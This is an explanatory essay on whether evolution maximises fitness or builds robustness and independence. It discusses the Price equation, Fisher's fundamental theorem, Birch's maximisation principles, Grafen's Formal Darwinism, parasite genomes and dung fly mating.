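# Does evolution optimise a goal or build robustness and independence?

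## What it means to say that evolution optimises or builds robustness

Evolution is change in the heritable characteristics of a population over generations. Biologists explain much of that change by natural selection, which occurs when individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those affect how many offspring an individual leaves. People sum up the long-run result in two ways. The optimisation account holds that evolution is best described as a process that raises or maximises some quantity, usually fitness. The robustness account holds that it is best described as producing things that withstand disturbance, persist, or depend less on their environment. Each account covers several distinct claims, and evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the others.

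### Selection, fitness and drift

Darwin used a population of wolves as one illustration of natural selection. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more young. The young tend to inherit long legs, so long legs spread over many generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the geneticist Richard Lewontin's conditions for this process: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. A population that meets these conditions will usually change, but selection can also keep it stable. For example, if each of two types reproduces better when it is the rarer one, selection moves their frequencies to an intermediate value and keeps them there.

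Organisms inherit genes, but predators and hard winters act on their bodies. Biologists therefore distinguish an organism's genotype, the gene variants (alleles) it carries, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from those genes in a particular environment. Different genotypes can produce the same phenotype, and one genotype can produce different phenotypes in different environments.

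Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type in a given environment and population. Because it is an expectation, identical twins have the same fitness even if lightning kills one of them. Fitness also depends on the units used to measure it. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) gives an example in which every individual splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two. A doubles each day while B grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41, so in ten days one A becomes 1,024 and one B becomes 32. The types are equally fit by offspring per individual, but A is much fitter by growth per day, which is the measure that predicts the outcome. The claim that evolution maximises fitness therefore has no definite meaning until the measure is specified.

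Gene frequencies also change by chance, because in any finite population some individuals die or fail to breed for reasons unconnected with their genes. This change is called genetic drift, and it is strong enough to eliminate most beneficial mutations. According to LessWrong's *Evolution*, a reference page on an online forum about rationality, a mutation that confers a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of surviving, and one that survives takes 875 generations on average to spread through a population of 500,000.

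### Three claims about optimisation

The philosopher Herbert Spencer gave the optimisation account its slogan, "survival of the fittest", in 1864. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which ties the rate of increase in fitness to the heritable variation in fitness. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, a picture of evolution that most biologists still use. It gives each genotype a height equal to its fitness, so that good combinations of genes form hills and bad ones form valleys. In the version for whole populations, height is mean fitness, the average across the population's members. Selection drives the population up the nearest slope, so the population may end on a low hill, separated from a higher one by a valley. Richardson (2022), in *Optimization in Evolutionary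 Ecology*, places Fisher and Wright in a tradition that treats selection as an optimising agent and that later included John Maynard Smith and E. O. Wilson.

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Birch sorts maximisation principles into four kinds and points out that Wright's picture contains two claims. The first is that selection pushes mean fitness upward. The second is that populations reach a stable equilibrium where mean fitness is highest, and only there. The first could hold without the second, because a population's mean fitness could rise reliably and still stop short of any peak. Ecologists who study animal behaviour mostly rely on a different claim, that organisms behave as if they were pursuing their own fitness, each doing the best it can with the options it has.

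Small models show how these come apart. Take one gene with two alleles, A and a, at frequencies *p* and *q* = 1 − *p*, in a large population that mates at random. The standard rule for the frequency of A in the next generation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is

$$p' = \frac{p^2 w_{AA} + pq\,w_{Aa}}{\bar{w}}, \qquad \bar{w} = p^2 w_{AA} + 2pq\,w_{Aa} + q^2 w_{aa}$$

where each *w* is the fitness of a genotype and the denominator is mean fitness. Now let AA have fitness 0.8, Aa 1 and aa 0.2. So long as both alleles are present, mean fitness rises until *p* reaches 0.8. There it stands at 0.84, the highest value that any *p* can give. The upward push is real and so is the summit. But at the summit 68 per cent of newborns are AA or aa and so have a worse phenotype than Aa, which means that most of the population is not doing the best that the available options allow.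 Sickle-cell anaemia has this structure: in malarial regions one copy of the sickle allele protects its carrier, and two copies cause the disease.

The reverse can happen in a forest, where selection can lower mean fitness while leaving every plant doing the best it can, given its neighbours. Suppose that plants in an all-short stand make 10 seeds each and plants in an all-tall stand make 7, because trunks use resources that could go into seeds. A single tall plant among short ones makes 12, since it takes their light, and a single short plant among tall ones makes 3. If seed numbers vary in a straight line between these extremes, tall plants out-reproduce short ones at every mixture, and tallness takes over. Mean fitness falls from 10 to 7, its lowest value, and stays there. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, concludes more generally that none of his four principles entails any of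 the others.

### A maximised quantity is not a goal

A process can reliably raise or lower a quantity without having a goal, which is a state that some agent represents and steers towards. For example, a soap film stretched across a wire loop takes the shape with the least area, and physicists can predict that shape by minimising area, but the film has no goal. The push claim requires only the recursion above. An allele's frequency next year depends on how well its bearers reproduce now, not on what its spread will later do to mean fitness, so an allele can spread even if the forest ends up with fewer seeds.

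The claim about organisms is only that they behave as if they had purposes. Birch notes that biologists can model an organism as a rational agent whatever its cognitive sophistication, because the model describes the strategies that selection tends to leave behind. They can model a bacterium this way as well as an ape. Even an animal that does have goals may not have fitness as one of them. LessWrong gives the example of human taste. If taste buds adjusted to maximise fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They don't, because the preference for calories developed where calories were scarce and persists where they are plentiful.

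The same page describes relative reproductive fitness as a "single clear criterion" that selection optimises, and evolution as brainless and accidental. These descriptions are compatible, but the word "single" is doubtful, given how much depended on whether fitness was measured as offspring per individual or offspring per day.

### Four claims about robustness

The robustness account comes partly from physiology. Claude Bernard, a nineteenth-century French physiologist, observed that the blood and other fluids bathing an animal's tissues stay much the same while the weather and the food supply change. He called these fluids the *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment. The biographical page *Claude Bernard, 1813--1878* traces his best-known sentence, "The fixity of the internal environment is the condition for free life", to his book *Phénomènes de la vie*. According to *Claude Bernard,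 The "Milieu Intérieur", and Regulatory Physiology*, he made regulation central to the idea only late in his career. Bernard's sentence is about how bodies work, and turning it into a thesis about where evolution leads takes a further step.

The English zoologist Julian Huxley took that step. In *Essays of a Biologist*, he already saw a real advance running through the history of life, produced by "blind" variation and an equally blind sifting. By the 1940s he had defined evolutionary progress as a rise in the upper level of control over the environment and independence of it. His examples follow Bernard closely. In the simpler sea animals, the salt content of the blood follows that of the water. The higher fishes hold it almost constant, and birds and mammals also hold their temperature constant. Huxley thought that natural selection was enough to explain all this, so he saw robustness as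 a result of selection, not a rival explanation. Spencer, who coined the optimisation slogan, belongs to both camps, because he too had taken growing independence as a mark of evolutionary advance.

What people now gather under "robustness and independence" comes to four separate properties, and each needs its own measurement.

Mutational robustness is how well an organism keeps working when its genes mutate. Biologists measure it by introducing mutations in a fixed environment and counting how many do harm. Environmental robustness is how well an organism keeps working when its surroundings change. To measure this, biologists keep the genes fixed and vary the temperature, salinity or food supply.

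Persistence is the continued existence of a lineage or system over time. It does not require reproduction, so it fits awkwardly with selection as biologists usually define it. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which no individuals reproduce and one type dies of disease faster than the other. The mix of types changes and the sturdier type remains, but he largely accepts the view that such culling is only a part of evolution by natural selection.

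The biologist Bernd Rosslenbroich uses "autonomy" to mean that the environment has less direct influence on an organism, which has more internal regulation and flexibility. Autonomy differs from environmental robustness, though the two are easy to confuse. A worm that survives changes in an estuary's salinity, even though its body fluids change with the water, is environmentally robust but has very little autonomy.

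These properties diverge in tapeworms, which have become much less autonomous than their free-living flatworm ancestors. *What helminth genomes have taught us about parasite evolution* (Zarowiecki and Berriman, 2014) reports that some tapeworms have lost the gut, the light-sensing organs, the pigment and every free-living stage of life. They absorb food through the skin. The group has also lost much of its ability to make fatty acids, cholesterol, purines (components of DNA) and amino acids, and takes what it needs from the host. *The genomes of four tapeworm species reveal adaptations to parasitism* (Tsai and colleagues, 2013) reports that 34 families of homeobox genes, which help to lay out the body in other animals, are missing.

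Tapeworms show that a lineage can become almost wholly dependent on its hosts and still persist for longer than mammals have existed. *Tapeworm Eggs in a 270 Million-Year-Old Shark Coprolite* (Dentzien-Dias, Poinar and colleagues, 2013) describes a cluster of 93 eggs in a thin section of fossil shark dung from southern Brazil. One of the eggs probably contains a developing larva.

How robust parasitic worms are to their environment depends on the disturbance. The larvae of *Taenia hydatigena* can live in a very wide range of host species (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *The genome of the thin-necked bladder worm Taenia hydatigena reveals evolutionary strategies*). Inside a host, a worm also has shelter and a steady supply of food, and Zarowiecki and Berriman mention one tapeworm infection that lasted 53 years. Outside a host, most eggs of parasitic worms are fragile and soon decay.

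The gene lists don't show whether dependence on a host makes worms more or less robust to mutations. A worm with fewer synthesis pathways may have fewer backups when a gene fails. But once a host supplies an amino acid, a mutation that breaks the worm's own machinery for making it does no harm, so dependence can also make a worm more tolerant of mutations. Tapeworms also carry many extra genes resembling those for heat shock proteins, which protect cells under stress in other animals. These genes may not protect tapeworms in the same way, because the copies lack the code for a standard part of the protein. Biologists did not know their function when Zarowiecki and Berriman wrote. Only inducing mutations in living worms would show how well the worms tolerate mutations.

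### Processes and historical trends

"Evolution builds independence" might describe a process, meaning that selection tends to favour independence whenever organisms vary in it. It might also describe a trend, meaning that living things have become more independent over the last few billion years. The two claims need different evidence.

Experiments can test claims about processes. A biologist can found many populations from the same stock, keep them under the same conditions and observe how they change. Drift sends replicates in different directions, so if nearly all of them change in the same way, something other than drift is causing it. If they scatter, or if the direction reverses when the conditions change, there is no general tendency. A good test for independence would compare populations that get a nutrient constantly with populations that get it only occasionally. If the constantly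 supplied populations lose the ability to make the nutrient themselves, selection is favouring whatever is advantageous in local conditions, which sometimes includes independence.

In fossils and family trees, gains that outnumber losses across many separate branches are evidence for a trend, while losses that keep pace with gains are evidence against one. Even a well-supported trend does not establish that anything pushed evolution in that direction. If the earliest organisms had almost no internal regulation, their descendants could only spread towards more of it, so undirected change alone would tend to raise the highest level of regulation found among living species. A real push can also leave no trend if mass extinctions or shifts in climate keep reversing its effects.

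The trend version of the optimisation account is hard to state. A type has a fitness only in a given environment and population, so asking whether a horse is fitter than its ancestor of fifty million years ago has no clear meaning unless the two can compete in the same environment. Microbiologists can test bacteria against revived ancestors that were kept frozen, but palaeontologists can't do this with horses.

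The trend towards independence is easier to state, and parasites are the obvious evidence against it. *Evolution of parasitism along convergent lines* lists lost or reduced metabolic pathways in a wide range of groups, including parasitic plants that no longer photosynthesise. Zarowiecki and Berriman cite an estimate that at least half of all animals have a parasitic stage in their life cycle. They add that parasitic roundworms have lost far less of their metabolism than tapeworms, so the number of parasites does not show how much independence has been lost. Still, anyone who thinks that the average organism has grown more independent has to explain why parasitism is so common. Huxley did not have to, because he defined progress by the upper level alone and expected degenerate and unchanged forms to survive below it. The number of parasites cannot refute his claim, which concerns only the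 most independent species of each age and so tells us very little about what evolution usually does.

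## When natural selection maximises fitness

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that accounts for how selection changes any population in one generation. Much of the dispute about whether selection maximises fitness is about how to interpret this equation and a theorem of Fisher's that follows from it.

### The Price equation

Suppose that a population contains *N* parents. Parent *i* has some measurable trait with the value $z_i$ and leaves $w_i$ offspring. Offspring may differ from their parents, so let the offspring of parent *i* have the average value $z_i + \Delta z_i$. A parent with six offspring counts six times towards the next generation's average and a childless one does not count at all, so the new average is

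$$\bar{z}' = \frac{\sum_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If parents leave $\bar{w}$ offspring each on average, the denominator is $N\bar{w}$. Subtracting the parents' average $\bar{z}$ from both sides and multiplying by $\bar{w}$ gives

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i (z_i - \bar{z}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i \Delta z_i$$

The first sum is a covariance. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring and negative if they leave fewer. The second sum is an average over all parents of the difference between parent and offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. In the usual notation,

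$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Suppose there are four wolves, and each pup has only one parent. Two wolves have legs 70 cm long and leave one pup each, and two have legs 80 cm long and leave three each. The average leg length is 75 cm, the average number of pups is 2, and the covariance between leg length and number of pups is 5. If pups match their parents exactly, the average leg length rises by 5/2, or 2.5 cm, to 77.5 cm. If the pups of long-legged wolves are instead 1 cm shorter in the leg than their parents, the transmission term is −1.5, which reduces the gain by 1.5/2, or 0.75 cm.

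Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, derives the equation in the same way, using only the definition of an average. The equation therefore holds for every population, and people have applied it to learning algorithms as well as to organisms. Because it is so general, it gives only the change in an average, not the full list of genotypes in the next generation, so nobody can use it alone to simulate a population over many generations.

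Biologists usually call the covariance term "selection", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this conflicts with another common usage, which equates selection with the fitness values. If the genotypes AA, Aa and aa have fixed fitnesses of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, one generation of random mating takes the frequency of allele A from 50 to 56 per cent, but only from 90 to 92 per cent when A is already common. Selection is equally strong in both cases if it means the fitness values, but the covariance is smaller in the second. This matters for the optimisation account because the claim that selection pushes fitness upward depends on which part of the total change biologists attribute to selection.

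### Fisher's theorem

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with fitness is its variance, so for organisms that reproduce asexually

$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta w)}{\bar{w}}$$

A variance is never negative, so if every offspring had exactly its parent's fitness, the second term would be zero and mean fitness could only rise or stay level. Mean fitness can fall only through the second term, which includes the effects of a worse climate, tougher competitors and harmful mutations.

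Sexual reproduction complicates this because parents pass on alleles and not whole genotypes. Fisher dealt with it by assigning each allele an "average effect" on fitness, a number chosen so that the sum of an organism's two numbers comes as close as possible to its actual fitness. "As close as possible" means that the squared errors, weighted by how common each genotype is, add up to the least possible total. Call an organism's sum *g*. The leftover part of its fitness is uncorrelated with *g*, which is a general property of least-squares fits, so the covariance of fitness with *g* equals the variance of *g*. Geneticists call this the additive genetic variance, $\sigma_A^2$. Now put *g* into the Price equation. If each allele has a fair chance of entering each egg or sperm, and if every allele keeps the average effect that it has now, the transmission term is zero on average and

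$$\Delta_F \bar{w} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar{w}}$$

This is Fisher's fundamental theorem in a version for separate generations. Fisher worked in continuous time and with many genes at once.

The sickle-cell-like model with fitnesses of 0.8, 1 and 0.2 shows why the theorem uses the additive variance. When A reaches a frequency of 0.8, the variance in fitness among newborns is still 0.0256. But copies of A and copies of a are, on average, in newborns with the same fitness, 0.84. The additive variance is therefore zero, and mean fitness does not change.

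For decades most geneticists took Fisher's fundamental theorem to mean that mean fitness never falls. Wright took it as proof that populations climb the peaks of his adaptive landscape. Fisher had compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, but he objected to that reading, and in 1941 he constructed an example in which an evolving population's mean fitness falls. Price explained this in 1972 by arguing that Fisher had meant only the part of the change in mean fitness that would occur if the average effects of genes stayed constant. Read this way, the theorem is exact for almost any genetic system.

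The mathematical geneticist Warren Ewens did the most to spread the new reading, and Grafen traces how Ewens changed his mind between two editions of one textbook. In 1979 Ewens took the theorem to be about the total change and called it untrue. In 2004 he accepted the theorem and distinguished it from what he named the "mean fitness increase theorem", which holds only in special cases, roughly those in which the effects of alleles add up.

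### Selection for defection

A population of cooperators and defectors shows how large the omitted part can be. Individuals meet in random pairs and then reproduce asexually. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none. Game theorists call this pattern a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If half the population are cooperators and half are defectors, a cooperator can expect (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 offspring and a defector (5 + 1)/2 = 3, so mean fitness is 2.25. Each type lies 0.75 from the mean, so the variance is 0.5625. Dividing the variance by mean fitness gives 0.25, the gain that Fisher's theorem covers. Cooperators contribute a third of the next generation and defectors two thirds. If the two types kept their old fitnesses of 1.5 and 3, the new mean would be 2.5, again a gain of 0.25.

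Both types have lower fitness now, because a random partner is less likely to cooperate. A cooperator can expect 1 offspring instead of 1.5, and a defector about 2.33 instead of 3. Mean fitness is therefore 1.89, which is 0.61 lower than if only the proportions had changed. This loss is more than twice the gain from the change in proportions. The second term of the Price equation gives the same figure: half of 1.5 × (−0.5) plus half of 3 × (−0.667) is −1.375, and dividing by 2.25 gives −0.61.

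In the next generation, Fisher's part is +0.21 and the rest is −0.60, so mean fitness drops again, to 1.50. If *x* is the share of cooperators, a defector always leaves 1 + *x* more offspring than a cooperator, so *x* shrinks in any mixture. Mean fitness is 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which falls to 1 as *x* shrinks to 0, the lowest value any mixture can have.

Grafen and the theoretician Steven Frank have both treated Fisher's part of the change, here the 0.25, as the part due to natural selection, which would make the 0.61 the effect of something else. Price endorsed this view and then expressed doubts in the same paper. Ewens rejects it, and Birch sides with Ewens. The example supports Ewens and Birch. The weather and the food supply did not change, and cooperators did worse because selection had made defectors more common. Crediting selection with the gain but not with the loss it caused does not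 show which way selection changes fitness.

Okasha has proposed solving this by treating Fisher's part as what selection would do "in a constant environment". For this to work, the environment has to include the frequencies of other genes, even the other copy of the same gene in the same body. Birch thinks this makes the claim trivial. When fitness depends on frequencies, selection can't act in a constant environment of this kind, because selection changes frequencies. The claim therefore no longer rules out any case in which selection fails to raise mean fitness. Ewens finds a more modest use for the theorem. Biologists can calculate Fisher's part without knowing who mates with whom, but they need that information to calculate the rest.

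### Birch's four principles

Birch labels his four kinds of maximisation principle MAX-A to MAX-D. MAX-A and MAX-B concern mean fitness, and MAX-C and MAX-D concern individuals.

| Principle | Claim | A case against it |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Defectors take over, and mean fitness stays at its minimum |
| MAX-B | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises mean fitness | Mean fitness falls in every generation while defectors spread |
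| MAX-C | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the best phenotype available to it | The sickle-cell equilibrium, where many newborns have a worse phenotype than others |
| MAX-D | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves a population towards the point where every organism has the best phenotype available to it | Selection makes the best phenotype rarer in the sickle-cell model |

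MAX-A and MAX-B hold in one familiar setting. If a single gene affects only survival, mating is random, and each genotype's fitness does not depend on how common that genotype is, then mean fitness rises and stable equilibria are peaks of mean fitness. Birch stresses that relaxing any of these assumptions removes the guarantee.

The standard reference for what happens with two genes is a model that the statistician P. A. P. Moran published in 1964. In it, mean fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any fitness peak, although each genotype's fitness is fixed. This happens because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. The mechanism is easier to see in a much simpler case, where each individual carries one copy of each of two genes. The combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, while the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. If the population starts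 with equal numbers of AB and ab, half of all random matings are between unlike parents. If the genes mix freely, half of the offspring of those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.875 in a single generation.

Moran concluded that there is no such thing as an adaptive landscape. This is right about the general case, but it goes too far if it means that populations never climb, since they do in the one-gene models. A population that stops on a slope or in a valley has not reached even a local peak, unlike one that stops on one of Wright's low hills.

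The case that selection maximises fitness is even weaker under frequency dependence, where a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Summarising over fifty years of results, Birch says that mean fitness then does not reliably rise and is rarely at a maximum when evolution stops. In 1967 the geneticist Sacks showed that a population can even settle stably at a minimum of mean fitness.

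Later theorists proposed that these minima help explain how diversity arises. For example, a population of large-beaked birds might live on an island where medium-sized seeds are the most plentiful and each bird's beak size determines which seeds it eats best. Birds with beaks closer to the medium size do better, so selection moves the whole population there. But once nearly every bird eats medium seeds, those seeds run short, and a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak does better than its neighbours. Selection has then brought the population to a local fitness minimum. Theorists call this an evolutionary branching point, because the population may split there into two lines that evolve apart. MAX-A therefore can't be repaired by counting only equilibria to which populations return after a small push, since populations also converge on branching points, which are minima.

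Heterozygote advantage, the case in which carriers of two different alleles are fittest, is compatible with MAX-A and MAX-B but is a problem for the two principles about individuals. In the model with fitnesses of 0.8, 1 and 0.2, if both alleles are equally common at the start, half of the newborns are Aa, the fittest type. That share falls to 32 per cent as selection brings the population to its peak mean fitness. MAX-B and MAX-D, read as claims about the short term, therefore cannot both be true of this population.

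Selection can also have no stopping point, which is a problem for MAX-D. In some populations, type 1 outcompetes type 2, type 2 outcompetes type 3, and type 3 outcompetes type 1, as in rock, paper, scissors. Each type spreads when the type it outcompetes is common, and after a full cycle the organisms are no closer to any optimum than when they started.

### The streetcar theory

Biologists who study behaviour reply that the sickle-cell equilibrium may not last, because it is stable only as long as no better mutation appears. A new mutation might protect its carriers against malaria without causing anaemia in anyone. If those carriers had a fitness of 1 and the population mean were 0.84, the mutation's frequency would grow by about 19 per cent per generation while it was rare, provided that it escaped early loss by chance.

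In 1996, the theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein developed this idea into what he called the streetcar theory of evolution. A population, like a streetcar, may halt at several temporary stops that depend on genetic detail, until mutations change the genetic machinery and get it moving again. It halts permanently only at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no individual could do better by changing its behaviour while the others do not change theirs. The all-defector population is such a state, since a lone cooperator would leave no offspring and a defector leaves 1. The theory therefore supports MAX-C for final stops, but it does not support MAX-A, because the defectors' mean fitness is at its minimum. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, similarly accepts that traits at a stable equilibrium can be a "best response" to the rest of the population,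 and adds that the situation is different where evolution never reaches such an equilibrium.

No theorem can settle whether real populations ever reach their final stop, because that depends on whether the right mutations occur and whether the conditions that favour a trait last long enough for them to spread. The theorists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who proved related results, expect populations to reach the long-run optimum only if selection on the trait stays the same during the slow move from one genetic equilibrium to the next. They expect populations in a newly colonised habitat to be at a temporary stop. Birch points out that, on the streetcar theory, selection cannot optimise by itself and often needs mutation to remove an obstacle before it can go on. This fits poorly with the optimisation account's usual emphasis on selection.

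### Formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen, an Oxford zoologist, set out to connect selection with optimal behaviour without relying on lucky mutations. His project, Formal Darwinism, links the Price equation to what economists call an optimisation programme, a precise statement of the problem of finding which of a set of possible choices maximises a given quantity (the maximand). For Grafen, the choices are phenotypes and the maximand is fitness.

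Under this setup, much of the older criticism looks misdirected. Grafen argues that geneticists who asked whether mean fitness rises were asking which gene frequencies would be best for a population, whereas a biologist who studies foraging asks which way of foraging would be best for one bird, given what birds can do. A bird cannot vary gene frequencies, so a proof that mean fitness sometimes falls has no bearing on whether birds forage well. He is right about this, and Okasha and Paternotte (2014) agree in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*. They add that, conversely, maximum mean fitness does not guarantee the best outcome for each individual. When two kinds of individual have to coordinate, a population may reach the highest possible mean fitness at an equilibrium that leaves one kind worse off than another equilibrium would.

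Grafen's results use two further notions. There is "scope for selection" if some possible gene would be expected to change in frequency, whether or not any organism carries it. There is "potential for positive selection" if some available phenotype would spread if an organism had it. The results themselves are four conditional statements, which he calls links:

1. If every individual has the best available phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
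2. If all individuals fall short of the best phenotype and do so equally, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential.
3. If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope for selection, and each gene's change in frequency equals its covariance with fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential for selection, every individual has the best available phenotype.

Link 4 has a short proof in the simplest case, where chance plays no part. If no possible gene would change in frequency, the covariance in the Price equation is zero for every way of assigning scores to individuals. If each individual's score is its number of offspring, the covariance is the variance in offspring number. This variance is therefore zero, so all individuals have the same number of offspring. If one individual's phenotype then changed so that it left δ more offspring, a gene carried only by that individual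 would have a covariance with offspring number of δ(*n* − 1)/*n*² in a population of *n*. This is positive whenever δ is. If no available phenotype would spread, δ is never positive, so no individual could leave more offspring by changing its phenotype.

Grafen says that proofs this simple add little, but the same method gives a less obvious result when luck matters. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, and that the average individual leaves 1 offspring in a bad year and 4 in a good one. A cautious type leaves 2 in a bad year and 3 in a good one, while a bold type leaves 1 and 5. The bold type has more offspring on average, 3 against 2.5. But the expected change in gene frequency depends on the number of offspring relative to the population's average in the same year. By this measure the cautious type scores (2/1 + 3/4)/2 = 1.375 and the bold type (1/1 + 5/4)/2 = 1.125, so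 selection favours caution. An extra offspring counts for more when the population's average is low. Grafen can therefore derive the measure of fitness that suits the links, whereas other biologists have often simply picked one.

### Inclusive fitness and the unity of organisms

Grafen (2002) first proved the links in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, and claimed to have given biologists' assumption about fitness "a secure logical foundation". His proofs assumed that there was no mutation, that alleles had fair chances of entering eggs and sperm, and that all individuals faced the same problem. They also assumed that one individual's fitness did not depend on what others did, which rules out most of what is interesting about animal behaviour.

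In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behaviour by changing the quantity being maximised to inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. Inclusive fitness adds an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, to its effects on its own. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. If a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its full sister can raise three more, its inclusive fitness changes by −1 + ½ × 3 = +0.5, and biologists would expect the behaviour to spread even though the bird itself leaves fewer young. For organisms that don't affect each other, inclusive fitness is the same as ordinary reproductive success. If evolved behaviour generally maximises any single quantity, inclusive fitness is the best candidate. In *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, Grafen treats it as a basic building block for theories of how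 societies evolve. He attributes geneticists' denial that selection maximises anything to a misunderstanding of what "fitness maximization" means.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its traits share a single purpose, meaning that they evolved because they contribute to the same overall end. A hawk's eyes, wings and talons all help it to survive and breed, so a biologist can reasonably ask what the hawk's best strategy is. If its traits worked towards different ends, the hawk would not be pursuing any single end, even in an "as if" sense.

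Some genes break this unity. An allele normally enters half of its carrier's eggs or sperm, but a few, which geneticists call drivers, enter far more. Suppose that a driver enters 90 per cent of its carrier's eggs or sperm and cuts the number of offspring by 30 per cent. It leaves 1.8 × 0.7 = 1.26 times as many copies as an ordinary allele, so it spreads despite harming its carriers' reproduction. In the Price equation, the covariance term is negative because carriers have fewer offspring, but the transmission term outweighs it. Grafen's assumption of fair chances excludes such genes by definition. In effect, it guarantees that the genes in a body gain from the same thing, which is close to what Okasha requires of an agent. Where the assumption fails, neither the mathematics nor the metaphor is well supported.

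### Objections to the links

The objection to the links is that they do not establish whether selection will produce good phenotypes, which is what behavioural biologists need to know. Nobody in this debate has shown that the links are false. Okasha and Paternotte argue that biologists who assume fitness maximisation rely on a wide enough range of variation for selection to work on, and on genetic arrangements that do not stop the best phenotype from taking over. The links require neither condition, so they would hold even if almost every species were stuck with poor phenotypes because of the way its genes worked.

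Birch locates the gap in what Grafen substitutes for equilibrium, the absence of scope and potential for selection. A population at the sickle-cell equilibrium is stable, yet it has scope for selection by Grafen's definition, because there *could* be a gene that conferred resistance without anaemia. Conversely, a population in which every individual happens to be a heterozygote has neither scope nor potential for selection, because all are equally fit and none could do better. Yet half of the next generation are homozygotes, and with the fitnesses used earlier the mean drops from 1 to 0.75. So the absence of scope and potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium. Grafen's links also apply equally well to populations that keep cycling through the same states, so they cannot show that selection tends towards an optimum.

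Birch later softened this a little in his companion article, allowing that Grafen, like Hammerstein, may be using a special concept of equilibrium under which MAX-C is true. It remains an open question whether evolving populations reliably tend to reach such equilibria.

In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar is more worried about frequency dependence than about heterozygotes. He finds it implausible that populations under frequency-dependent selection maximise mean fitness or anything closely related to it. He also asks whether selection for inclusive fitness still counts as selection on individuals, which Grafen's programme was meant to connect with good design. Two of Grafen's collaborators had suggested dealing with frequency dependence by treating the current mix of behaviours in the population as part of the shared environment. Each individual then has a well-defined best choice, but that choice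 may change every generation. This causes no difficulty for cooperators and defectors, because defection is the best reply to any mixture. In rock, paper, scissors, however, the best choice keeps changing and the population never settles on it, which does not fit the picture of organisms that have settled on the best they can do.

Grafen had described the heterozygote case himself before his critics wrote, and had admitted that the way the links still hold in that case seems to involve "an element of evasion". Even so, he maintained that biologists can expect something close to fitness maximisation except in particular kinds of circumstances. Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows that the exceptions are rare, given that interactions between genes are common. They say that if research that assumes maximisation keeps succeeding, that success justifies the assumption, and the links add nothing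 to the justification.

In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen (2014) replied to the commentaries and admitted some overselling, particularly over whether the project covers all design in organisms. He emphatically rejected every claim of substantive technical error, but left open the fundamental question of whether an optimisation programme is the right way to represent design at all. He welcomed a suggestion from Okasha and Paternotte that the links are better seen as axioms for the concept of fitness. Biologists have long argued over how to define fitness. If they require it to satisfy the links, link 3 alone fixes it up to the addition of a constant. This definition seems to be the most secure achievement of Formal Darwinism. It identifies the quantity that organisms would be maximising if they were maximising anything, but fieldwork has to establish whether they are.

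### Dung flies and conditional principles

One of the best-known pieces of such fieldwork concerns the yellow dung fly. Males gather at fresh cowpats, where females come to lay, and the last male to mate with a female fertilises most of her eggs. The longer he copulates, the more eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for the next female. In the 1970s the zoologist Geoff Parker treated this as a problem of optimal timing. If *g*(*t*) is the share of eggs that a male gains by copulating for *t* minutes, and he needs *T* minutes to find another female and to guard her while she lays, he does best by maximising *g*(*t*)/(*T* + *t*). The best moment to stop comes when his current rate of gain has fallen to the long-run average:

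$$g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T + t}$$

Parker measured *g* by experiment and found that *T* averaged 156 minutes. From these he predicted that copulation would last 41 minutes, and the observed average was 36 minutes.

An error of five minutes is small for a model that contains no genetics. The result is evidence that male dung flies come close to the best timing available to them, in the sense of MAX-C, but it doesn't support MAX-A. A male who times his mating well mostly takes paternity from other males, and the females lay about as many eggs either way, so the whole population could have perfect timing without leaving any more offspring. The five-minute error could mean that the flies fall short of the optimum or that Parker left out some disadvantage of staying, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

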